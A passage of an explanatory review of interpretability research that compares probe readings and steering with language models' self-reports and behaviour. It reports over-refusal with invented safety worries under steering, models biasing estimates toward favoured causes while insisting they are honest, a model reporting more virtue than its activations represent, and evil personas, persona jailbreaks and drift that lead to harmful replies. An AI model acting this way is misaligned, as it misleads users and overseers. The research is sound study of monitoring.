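These readings and ratings concern motives that the model attributes to another person, not the model's own values. A low reading for intent to harm or a high rating for duty therefore doesn't show that the model itself is harmless or dutiful. The prompts also told the model to answer as a member of the German public with a given age and gender, so even the ratings are partly a guess about what such a person would say.

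The comparison is unusually direct because the rating and the reading come from the same token, just before the answer. For the rating, Wu and Shi multiplied each digit by the probability the model gave it and added the results, so equal chances of 4 and 5 count as 4.5. They then rescaled both measures so that training texts stating the motive average 1 and those stating its opposite average 0. They treated intent to harm as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others.

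Concealment would make the rating lower than the reading. The researchers registered their test in advance for the versions in which Bauer goes to the compliance office or the authorities, and ran it with 200 new simulated respondents per version. To get 95% intervals, they resampled the 70 training events 10,000 times and refitted the probes and anchors each time. The table gives the rating minus the reading:

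| Motive | Tells nobody | Compliance office | Authorities | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | -0.37 (-0.78 to -0.27) | +0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) | +0.61 (0.40 to 0.84) | +0.64 (0.42 to 0.84) |
| Concern for others | +0.92 (0.63 to 1.47) | +0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) | +0.67 (0.49 to 0.87) | +0.23 (0.08 to 0.53) |
| Self-interest | +0.25 (-0.04 to 0.42) | -0.05 (-0.21 to 0.13) | -0.03 (-0.20 to 0.15) | +0.29 (0.09 to 0.51) |
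| Intent to harm | +0.08 (-0.08 to 0.21) | -0.12 (-0.12 to 0.06) | -0.15 (-0.15 to 0.06) | -0.07 (-0.15 to 0.19) |

In the registered test, the model's ratings did not differ detectably from the probe readings for self-interest or intent to harm, but they were clearly higher for duty and concern. When Bauer went to the compliance office, for example, the reading for concern was 0.05 and the rating was 0.79. Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents and reports little malice, but reports more virtue than it represents.

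The result for intent to harm is less secure than the one for self-interest, because both registered gaps lie at the very edge of their intervals. Nearly all the resamples gave a value above the original estimate, so the resampling itself shifted the result. Another standard way of calculating the intervals, which corrects for such a shift, would give about -0.30 to -0.12 for the compliance office and -0.36 to -0.15 for the authorities, both of which exclude zero. Slight concealment is therefore still possible, but large concealment is unlikely because the readings themselves were only 0.10 and 0.16.

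### Checking that the probe can detect a motive

A low reading is evidence that a motive is absent only if the probe would have detected the motive if it were present. Wu and Shi therefore added a sentence that explicitly said Bauer wanted to harm the colleague. The reading for intent to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, about the level of the training texts. Adding a sentence about advancing Bauer's career raised the reading for self-interest to between 0.57 and 0.68.

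In a harder test, the text only implies the motive. Adding a sentence that gave Bauer a reason to resent the colleague raised the probe's reading for intent to harm by 0.24 (0.11 to 0.41) and the model's rating by 0.20 (0.19 to 0.22), so the two measures rose together for this motive.

When a sentence placed Bauer and the colleague in competition for the same position, the model's rating for self-interest rose by 0.50 (0.47 to 0.54), but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03 (-0.05 to 0.32). The model computes its rating from the activation at the same token the probe reads, so the information that raised the rating must have been there in some form, but the probe mostly failed to detect it. This weakens the finding that the model conceals no self-interest, because the probe might not have detected self-interest that the story only implied.

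The same problem may explain part of the gap for duty. In the training texts, every event appears with all four motives, so training would not have taught the probe to infer a motive from an action. People often make this inference, and reporting fraud is fair evidence of a sense of duty. If the model makes it too, its rating would rise but the probe's reading would not. In that case the two would measure different quantities, and the higher rating would not be an exaggeration.

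There is also some evidence of exaggeration. The model's ratings for duty in the original story, 1.05 to 1.26 when Bauer reported the fraud, were already higher than its average for texts that state duty outright. Wu and Shi acknowledge that their measurements do not show where the extra duty arises and that the probes may not capture everything the model represents about motives.

The model's free-text answers also count against a trained reluctance to mention malice, since it was willing to attribute malice when the story gave it a reason. In an earlier study, 201 people read a similar story about an insurance employee and explained the employee's behaviour in their own words. Depending on the version, 8.5 to 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's completions. When the story gave the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such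 a wish in 55 to 93% of its completions. When the story included an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, Gemma did so in 0 to 7%.

Wu and Shi also tried to change the ratings by steering. At one layer, they added a multiple of the difference in mean activations between texts stating a motive and texts stating its opposite. Adding 0.88 times the difference for intent to harm made the model's average rating for that motive match people's. The same shift brought the rating for self-interest almost to the human level, but raised the rating for concern from 0.53 to 0.78 points above it. The rating for duty hardly changed until the shift reached 0.8 times the difference, and then it fell steeply. The ratings therefore depend on these directions, but a direction computed for one motive can also change the ratings for others.

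The steering directions are also not the directions that the probes read. Steering along the probe's own direction for intent to harm moved the rating by at most 0.07 on the anchored scale, even at five times the distance between the anchors. At 10 to 20 times that distance, the model could no longer answer with a digit. The steering results therefore do not show that the model uses what the probe measures.

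### Asking a model about its own state

Martorell and Bianchi compared probe readings of four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) with what models said about themselves. They used eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user about topics such as moving house or baking sourdough.

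After each turn, the researchers made a copy of the conversation and added a question such as how happy the model was "right now", from 0 to 9. The question and answer never became part of the original conversation. They calculated the rating from the probabilities of the digits, as Wu and Shi did, and took the probe's reading at three points:

- before the question, averaged over the assistant's last reply
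- after the question, at the token where the model begins its answer
- in the original conversation, at the token where it begins its next ordinary reply

The third reading shows what the probe would have given at a similar point if nobody had asked a question. The reading after the question typically differed from it by about 3 standard deviations. The topic of the question made little difference. The wellbeing reading fell by an average of 2.85 standard deviations after a question about the length of the last reply, and by 2.81 after one about happiness. Questions about the user's mood had similar effects.

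The lower reading may mean that the question changes the model's state. Psychologists have observed something similar in people, whose bodily response to an emotional situation can change when someone asks about their feelings. But all the questions also told the model to reply with only a number, and the researchers had trained the probes on ordinary replies. Preparing to print a digit is quite different from preparing to write a friendly paragraph, so the answer format may have lowered the reading without changing anything that deserves the name "wellbeing". Letting the model answer the same questions in prose would help to separate the two explanations.

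The ratings were closely related to neither reading, but they followed the one after the question better. Martorell and Bianchi calculated how much of the variation in ratings within conversations each reading explained, after removing the average trend over the turns. Each combination of a model and a state counts as one case:

| Reading | Cases with a significant positive association | Variance explained in those cases | Variance explained in all 32 cases |
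|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 13 of 32 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| After the question | 19 of 32 | 13.6% | 8.4% |

Even the 13.6% may overstate the agreement, because the activation after the question also produces the rating. A probe at that point may partly detect the digit the model is about to write. Over whole conversations, the reading before the question and the rating often moved in opposite directions. From the first turn to the tenth, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the reading fell by 0.63 standard deviations.

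The ratings were not specific either. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 cases, when choosing one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. The four ratings tended to rise and fall together, with a mean correlation of 0.23, although the probe readings after the question were almost uncorrelated. A model's ratings of its own state were associated almost as strongly with its ratings of the user's state as with its ratings of "the assistant". This suggests that the ratings partly reflect a general impression of the conversation.

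The probes could be at fault, since they were trained on replies written in a prescribed style, such as happy or sad. Martorell and Bianchi tested them by steering replies in opposite directions and asking another model which reply sounded happier, more interested and so on. Its choice matched the steering in 63 to 97% of the pairs, depending on the case. The probes also gave higher readings to replies written under instructions to sound happy than to sound sad, and the same held for the other three states. They evidently measure the tone of a reply, at least roughly. A rating that hardly tracks the tone of the preceding reply is a poor measure of that tone, whether or not the model has any feelings.

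When the researchers steered the model throughout the conversation, including the question and answer, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 cases. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering only the part before the question moved the probe's reading for the last reply by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation but barely changed the rating, except for focus. Steering from the question onwards had 68 to 104% of the effect of steering throughout. The model apparently forms most of its rating when asked for it and makes little use of the earlier state that the probe measured. Asking how it had felt "while writing your last response" hardly changed this.

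An earlier version of the study, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, reported correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between ratings and readings in Llama 3.2 3B and concluded, much more optimistically, that numeric self-reports were a viable way to track emotive states. The later version has more models and conversations, and its statistics separate changes within a conversation from the general trend over turns. Because several things changed at once, the reason for the drop in correlation is unclear, but a single correlation between a probe and a self-report is evidently fragile evidence.

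A "benevolence" reading taken as the model begins to answer "How benevolent are you?" may differ from the reading during the work that prompted the question. Someone monitoring values would therefore do better to take the reading before asking about the value, or to ask in a copy of the conversation. The same applies to the welfare assessments that some developers carry out.

### Are stable scores better scores?

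Small changes in the wording of a personality questionnaire can considerably change a language model's scores. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proposes using activations instead. Its method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), covers the five traits of a standard personality model: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

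For each trait, the model answers questions under three prompts. One tells it to show the trait, one tells it to avoid the trait, and one is neutral. GPT-4.1 mini scores the first two sets of answers from 0 to 100. The activations then determine where the neutral answers lie between these extremes:

position = (neutral - low)·(high - low) / (high - low)·(high - low)

score = low score + position × (high score - low score)

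In the first formula, "high", "low" and "neutral" stand for the average activations under the three prompts. If the low and high answers score 5 and 90 for neuroticism, and the neutral activations lie 0.3 of the way along the line from low to high, the result is 5 + 0.3 × 85 = 30.5. Positions below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1.

Ma and colleagues varied the wording in ten ways and compared PVNI with two questionnaires and with judges' scores for free answers. PVNI scores varied least for every trait and model. For neuroticism in Qwen2.5 7B, their standard deviation was 0.83 points, compared with 18.10 and 8.98 for the questionnaires and 2.88 for the free answers.

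However, the wording changes differed between methods. In one of the two tests, the researchers added a line to the questionnaires, such as an instruction to adopt a consistent persona. For PVNI, they rewrote the instructions for the two extremes. Those instructions call for such pronounced behaviour that the judge's scores probably stay near the ends of the scale under any wording. PVNI's stability may therefore come partly from an easier test.

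Even on an equal test, stability would not make the scores correct. A score based on the number of letters in a model's name would never vary at all. Very unstable scores are a problem, because differences between models disappear in the noise, but stable scores can consistently measure the wrong thing. The four methods disagree about both the level of the traits and the order of the models, as these averages and standard deviations show:

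| Method | Extraversion, Qwen2.5 7B | Extraversion, Llama 3 8B | Conscientiousness, Qwen2.5 7B | Conscientiousness, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 60.0 ± 7.2 | 62.5 ± 6.9 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 77.7 ± 5.2 |
| Judged free answers | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 97.7 ± 1.9 |
| PVNI | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 | 87.6 ± 0.7 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |

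Llama scores higher than Qwen on extraversion under PVNI and the questionnaires, but lower in the judged answers. On conscientiousness, Qwen scores slightly higher than Llama, but only under PVNI. The methods can also give very different scores for the same model. Llama's neuroticism score is 12 based on its judged answers and 32 under PVNI.

Some instability may also be informative. If a model sounds outgoing under one wording and reserved under another, it may have no settled level of extraversion to measure. A method that returns nearly the same number each time would hide this. PVNI's score describes the model under a neutral prompt, but most customers use a model under a company's own system prompt.

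Ma and colleagues mainly claim that PVNI reduces variation between prompts. They do not claim that its absolute levels are accurate, and they did not compare the scores with the models' behavior. To find out whether Qwen or Llama is more conscientious, a researcher could give both the same long list of chores and count how many each finishes and checks.

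## Comparing the reading with what the model does

Behavior is the most direct evidence about a disposition. Several studies have compared probe readings with a model's behavior, mostly its choices between tasks and its replies to harmful requests.

### Turning choices into utilities

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a model's choices. They showed the model two tasks at a time, such as a competition mathematics problem and a request for a short story, and had it choose one and complete it. The 6,000 tasks came from real ChatGPT conversations, standard sets of instructions and mathematics problems, and two collections of harmful or ethically awkward requests.

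The researchers then gave each task a utility, the number that best explained the choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, states the formula:

probability of choosing A over B = Φ(utility of A - utility of B)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84% and a difference of 2 gives 98%. The method comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which also trained linear probes to predict utilities and found that the probes were more accurate in larger models.

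Only differences between utilities matter, so adding 10 to all of them would not change the predicted choices. A high utility means that the model chooses the task over most others in the pool, not that it likes the task in any absolute sense. A model that has to pick one of two tasks will rank even tasks it would normally refuse.

The probe never reads a pair of tasks. Gilg and colleagues gave the model each task alone and took the activation at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. They used ridge regression to predict the task's utility from this activation, with 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for choosing the penalty on large weights and 1,000 for testing. The test utilities came from a separate round of choices. The predictions correlated with them as follows:

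| Model | New tasks | Topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

These are strong results. For scale, the probe in the earlier report had a correlation of 0.86 and picked the task Gemma preferred in 77% of pairs. The most it could have scored on those pairs was about 87%, because even the fitted utilities do not explain every choice.

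A probe could do well here by recognising what a task is about, since Gemma tends to choose mathematics and avoid harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to predict the same utilities. The probes on the models' own activations did better for both models, by a wider margin on unseen topics. The earlier report had used a much smaller encoder, which reached only 0.35 on unseen topics, and a commenter objected that this was not a fair baseline. The author then tried the larger encoder, which came close to the 0.63 reached by a probe on Gemma's base model, the version before training as an assistant. Much of the model's choice can therefore be predicted from the text of the task, so the evidence about the model's internals is the margin by which its probe beats the encoder's.

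### Changing what the model prefers

A stronger test keeps the task the same and changes the model's preference. When Gilg and colleagues added an instruction such as "You adore cheese", the probe's readings for tasks about cheese changed along with the model's choices (correlation 0.95). The correlation over all tasks, including unrelated ones, was 0.65 in the earlier report. The researchers also set two preferences against each other, for example by telling the model that it loved mathematics and found cheese tedious, then offering it a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlation for such tasks was 0.88.

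In another test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked a subject. They ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's reading for each task differed between the two versions. The task on that subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both versions mention the subject, so the probe must be responding to the character's attitude towards it.

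The best-known result of the study concerns an "evil" persona. A prompt told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The researchers took 500 harmful requests and a harmless rewrite of each, and inserted a reply that did what the request asked. They read the probe at the end of that reply and subtracted the harmless reading from the harmful one:

| Probe trained on | Default assistant | Evil persona |
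|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | -4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | -3.23 | -1.01 |

The same direction gave harmful tasks low readings under the default assistant but higher readings than harmless tasks under the evil persona. Gilg and colleagues infer that the persona reuses the assistant's direction to represent the tasks it prefers as good. The encoder's readings for the same conversations did not reverse.

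However, the encoder's gap also shrank by more than two thirds, so much of the change can be predicted from the text. The probe's gap reversed cleanly only in Gemma at the end of the reply. It narrowed without changing sign at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both points in Qwen. The result is therefore good evidence that the reading depends on the persona, but weaker evidence that models in general represent an evil character's preferences this way.

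### How far a probe carries over to other personas

Gilg and colleagues next measured the utilities of six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona, and tested whether the probe trained on the default assistant could predict them. If the probe tracked only the assistant's own preferences, its predictions would correlate with a persona's utilities no better than the assistant's utilities do. The assistant's utilities have a correlation of -0.146 with the evil persona's, because the evil persona tends to like what the assistant dislikes. The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities.

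This shows that the activations contain information about the persona's preferences that the probe can read. But a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in utilities, far too little for useful predictions about single tasks. When a probe was trained on one persona and tested on another, the correlation averaged about 0.44 across all pairs. Among the six prompted personas, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on and at 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. The reading therefore responds to the current persona but matches the preferences of the probe's training persona more closely.

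Some transfers failed altogether. The earlier report found a correlation of -0.16 for the same Damien Kross character, using a slightly different token and layer. Gilg and colleagues also trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt. The default assistant's probe correlated at -0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's.

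Results were better in Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe beat the baseline for all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights, though this was using the best layer for each character. Training on a mix of personas also raised the average correlation for a new persona, from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four, with 2,000 training tasks in total in both cases.

### Steering the choice

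Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probed direction affects choices by adding it to Gemma's activations at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. They steered at layer 23, by up to 6% of the activations' average length. The probability of choosing a given task rose from about 0.01 when they steered hardest against it to about 0.99 when they steered hardest towards it. Steering with a random direction of the same size had no effect.

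The earlier report found a shift of only about 17%, even though it used pairs on which the model was undecided. The later study found that the effect is concentrated between layers 17 and 26 and peaks at layer 23. The earlier probe came from layer 31, which may explain much of the difference. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

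Steering also worked under all six personas, moving the probability from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. Outside of choices between tasks, steering Gemma at every token raised the share of harmful requests it carried out from 0 to 65%.

Accurate prediction does not guarantee that steering will work in the same model. The probe predicted utilities better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering changed the probability of a choice by only 0.06 in Qwen, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, but increasing the steering strength up to 40-fold did not make the effect much larger.

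The direction can change Gemma's choices, but Gemma does not need it to make them. When the researchers ablated the direction, removing it from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99% of choices stayed the same. When they removed a random direction instead, 75 to 96% stayed the same. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the computation over many directions, so it can choose without this one. Random directions oddly had a larger effect, perhaps because they overlap slightly with the single Gemma 3 coordinate that varies far more than the rest, so removing them disturbs it.

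The probe's direction is not the only one with information about preferences. After removing it, the researchers trained new probes that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but failed on unseen ones.

### Preference, obedience or fitting the part

Gilg and colleagues conclude that they have found an evaluative representation, meaning one that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Their reasons are that the reading predicts choices, changes when preferences change and, in Gemma, can control choices.

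A rival explanation is that the direction tracks compliance with the persona prompt. A prompt that says "You adore cheese" is close to an order to choose cheese, and the evil prompt tells the model to want harm. The researchers offer several replies:

- Steering can make the evil persona choose a harmless task, against its prompt.
- It still works when the persona prompt comes earlier in the conversation, separate from the choice.
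- The probe carries over to characters trained into Llama's weights, with no persona prompt to obey.
- When a prompt states two conflicting preferences, it does not settle which should win, yet the readings follow the model's choices.
- The researchers trained the probe without any persona prompt.
- Strong steering of the default assistant in either direction makes it turn down ordinary requests, with invented safety worries at one extreme and disdain for the work at the other.

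Together, these replies make simple obedience an unlikely explanation. The steering results are the strongest evidence against it, because a direction for obeying the prompt should push the evil persona towards harm whichever task the researchers steer. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, involving instructions or how prominent a task is in the context.

A commenter on the earlier report suggested that the direction might mark prominence, meaning whatever the model is likely to write about next. The author replied that the probe reads each task alone, so it cannot be comparing two options. This answers the objection for the readings but not for the steering, because there both tasks are in the prompt and making one more prominent could be enough to get it chosen.

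The probe also separates true from false statements, although its training labels came only from choices between tasks. On facts that both models knew, the average readings for true and false statements differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. The researchers see this as a sign that the direction covers evaluation in general, since an honest assistant would rather say true things. The text encoder did about as well on this test, so the separation alone is little evidence about the models' internals. When a prompt made Gemma a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to -1.84.

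That reversal is consistent with an evaluative direction, because a liar prefers falsehoods, but it is equally consistent with a direction for what is in character. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) began instead with probes for factuality and ethics in the same Gemma model. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, both readings flipped. They suspected that the probes were measuring which answer the model treated as the right behavior in the situation.

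An invented character who likes a task and one whom the task suits would make almost the same choices, so it is hard to distinguish the two in these studies. The difference matters less for making predictions than for naming the reading. If a dashboard labelled it "preference for this task", a user could not tell whether a high number came from an attractive task, a true statement or a reply that suited the role.

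### From choices to other conduct

Even a perfect probe for utilities would predict a model's behavior no better than the utilities themselves do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested how well utilities predict behavior in seven models. They fitted utilities to the models' choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices correctly, so the preferences were very consistent within that format.

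The researchers then had the same models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. They told the model that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. That outcome was either high or low in the model's own ranking. Three judge models compared the texts without knowing which outcome each was written for. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

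The judges could detect differences in effort. When the researchers urged the model to do its best, that version won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. Promising money to a plainly harmful cause gave a win rate of only 40.5% against offering nothing. The models could write better or worse and sometimes responded to the consequence, but their own ranking of the outcomes made no detectable difference. They may not have treated the imaginary sponsor as real, although the harmful causes still had an effect.

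Other kinds of behavior do follow preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold or, in another version, below it. Most models' estimates shifted toward the side that helped the cause, and Claude models often insisted their estimates were honest. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favored the recipient.

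These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. A giraffe estimate triggers the donation directly, whereas a slightly better essay only improves the odds in a competition. Betley and colleagues note that the biases are often small and do not assume that a model pursues the same values in every context. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit in strategic games, where models gave less weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment than their single choices had suggested. A probe trained on choices should therefore be tested on each other kind of behavior it is meant to predict.

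### The Assistant Axis and persona drift

The Assistant Axis tests a different link, between how far a model has moved from its usual character and how badly it behaves. Lu and colleagues computed the axis for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as the difference in means between the default assistant and the played roles. In a separate analysis, the main direction along which the roles differ was similar to this axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The axis therefore does not result only from the choice to subtract these two means.

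Lu and colleagues had three other models play users to see what moves a conversation along the axis, with 100 conversations per subject of up to 15 turns each. Coding and writing help kept the readings near the assistant's usual level. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them far from that level in all three models tested, a movement the researchers call "persona drift". The reading stayed steady after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits. It fell after messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, disclosed emotional distress or asked for a particular literary voice.

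The reading depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. A text encoder's vector for that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variation in its change from the previous turn. A monitor that saw only the user's messages could therefore predict much of the reading. To justify using the axis, a researcher would have to show that it predicts bad replies better than those messages do.

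Lu and colleagues tested whether the readings predict harmful replies by combining the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns. They paired each opening with 440 harmful requests as the second turn. Openings with readings further from the assistant tended to be followed by more harmful replies, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The readings therefore account for 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful replies between openings.

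In these tests, a reading near the assistant end of the axis was fairly reassuring, because openings there very rarely led to harmful replies. Further away, the outcome depended on the role. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A distant reading may also mean only that the model is telling a story, since *Many Are My Names* found that features which switch a model between assistant and narrator also move it along a similar axis. A distant reading was therefore a reason to look at the conversation.

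Individual conversations illustrate how the reading and the model's behavior can change together. In one, Qwen played a broker who arranges insider trading and at first consistently gave unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, the reading returned to the assistant's range, and Qwen refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns. In another, a simulated user came to believe they had awakened the model and mentioned that relatives were worried. The reading had fallen by the time Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often a low reading comes before such a reply.

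Lu and colleagues also intervened on the axis by capping, which sets a minimum for the reading:

new activation = h - v × min(v·h - τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the minimum reading. If τ is 5 and the reading is 3, the formula adds 2 units along the axis, and if the reading is already above 5, nothing changes. Setting τ near the assistant's average reading and capping 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

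A shift along the axis does not always explain the behavior that comes with it, though. *Social Priors* (2026) adapted a model to four different descriptions of AI users, and all four versions moved away from the assistant end. Capping the shift did not change how strongly each version endorsed its own description. Monitoring the axis would have detected a change in the model, but the endorsement did not depend on that shift.

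The usual level also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis in 31 languages for Qwen3 32B. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, while two independent Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. In every language except English, the default assistant's average reading fell below the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set from English data. An alarm at that level would flag an ordinary Swahili conversation as persona drift. Yoo and colleagues used machine translations that no person had checked, which may have affected the results for the weakest languages most.

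### The present state and a lasting trait

These studies justify predictions about the kinds of tasks and personas they sampled. Gilg's probe can predict which of two new tasks Gemma's default assistant will choose, and the Assistant Axis somewhat predicts harmful replies after a role-play prompt. Beyond those samples, predictions have had mixed results, as the sadist persona in Qwen's weights and the Swahili readings show.

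A probe's reading can change within a single conversation. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which the assistant gradually claims spiritual powers and finally calls itself a god. They had trained this factuality probe on opposite-day prompts as well as ordinary ones, so that reversed instructions alone would not distort its readings. Readings for basic science questions stayed about the same, but on questions about the conversation's topic, the probe began to rate false answers as factual and true ones as false. Gemma's own accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero. In a scripted debate in which the model argued both for and against its own consciousness, the readings switched back and forth with the side it was arguing.

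The readings were informative in these cases because they changed with the role. For the same reason, no single reading could have shown what the model would output once the role changed. Similarly, a blood pressure reading taken during an argument can be accurate for that moment, but a doctor takes readings on several days to diagnose chronic high blood pressure.

Most probes are not trained to predict the rest of the current reply. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish detecting a behavior in finished text from predicting it in advance. They studied six behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy, in four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. After each sentence of a response, they had the model continue ten times and counted how many continuations ended in the behavior. A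 linear probe trained on these frequencies identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91% of the time. A probe trained only on final answers did much worse, especially early in the reasoning. Probes built from finished responses, such as those for happy or benevolent replies, may also be poor at predicting behavior in advance.

Labels based on many continuations are closer to measuring a disposition than labels based on one response. In one example, two responses to the same prompt began "Okay, so I need to" and "Alright, so I need to", and the model went on to comply 70% of the time after one opening and 40% after the other. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) points out that activation probes generally target the current run rather than the spread of results over reruns and changed inputs. Kortukov's labels do cover reruns, but the reruns for each label start from a particular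 prompt and partly written response.

Averaging readings over many conversations is not enough to establish a lasting trait. Suppose Gemma plays the default assistant in 99% of conversations and the evil persona in 1%. In Gilg's experiment, the reading for harmful tasks minus the reading for harmless tasks was -4.52 for the default assistant and 1.15 for the evil persona. The average difference would then be 0.99 × (-4.52) + 0.01 × 1.15 = -4.46, almost the same as for the default assistant alone, so it would not show that the model favours harm in 1% of conversations.

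## Changing the probed direction and watching the behaviour

A probe can predict behaviour well from information the model never uses. To test whether a model uses a probed direction, researchers change its activations along that direction and see whether its output changes.

### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h:

new activation = h + α × v

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Ablation removes whatever the activation has along the probe's direction w:

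new activation = h - (w·h / w·w) × w

The toy probe with w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = -1 gave the activation (3, 1, 5) a reading of 1.6. Adding 2w changes the activation to (4.2, 2.6, 5) and the reading to 3.6. Ablating w changes the activation to (1.44, -1.08, 5) and the reading to -1. Ablation would give every other activation a reading of -1 too, so the probe could no longer distinguish between any two texts. These changes in the reading follow from arithmetic, so only a change in the model's subsequent behaviour counts as evidence about the model.

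Steering tests whether a change along the direction can alter the model's behavior, while ablation tests whether the model's usual behavior depends on that direction. The two tests can give different results. In Gemma, steering controlled choices between tasks almost completely, but ablation hardly affected them.

### Three controls

Any large enough change to the activations will affect the output, so researchers need to compare changes along the probed direction with equally large changes along random directions. If the random changes make the model just as generous, the effect is not specific to the generosity direction.

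The steered output also has to stay coherent. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.3 70B towards personality traits and got gibberish once the steering strength exceeded 0.4. A model that produces gibberish gives no harmful advice, so a researcher who counted only harmful replies could conclude that steering had made it harmless.

The third control is selectivity, which here means that the intervention leaves other properties alone. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, based on random labels, is a different measure.) *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) pairs it with completeness, which is how fully the intervention changes the property it targets, and combines the two:

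reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures selectivity as 1 minus the change in another property's probe probabilities, divided by the largest change possible. If steering for benevolence lowers a politeness probe's probability from 0.7 to 0.5, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.7, so selectivity is about 0.71. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. One that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness keeps its reliability low. Poor selectivity is a real problem for values, since steering Gemma's ratings of one motive also changed its ratings of others.

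### Information a model holds but does not use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed that a model need not use information that a probe can read. For each of six grammatical properties, they trained a linear classifier on the final activations of BERT, an older Google model, and removed the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this on what was left until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the reduced activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

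| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
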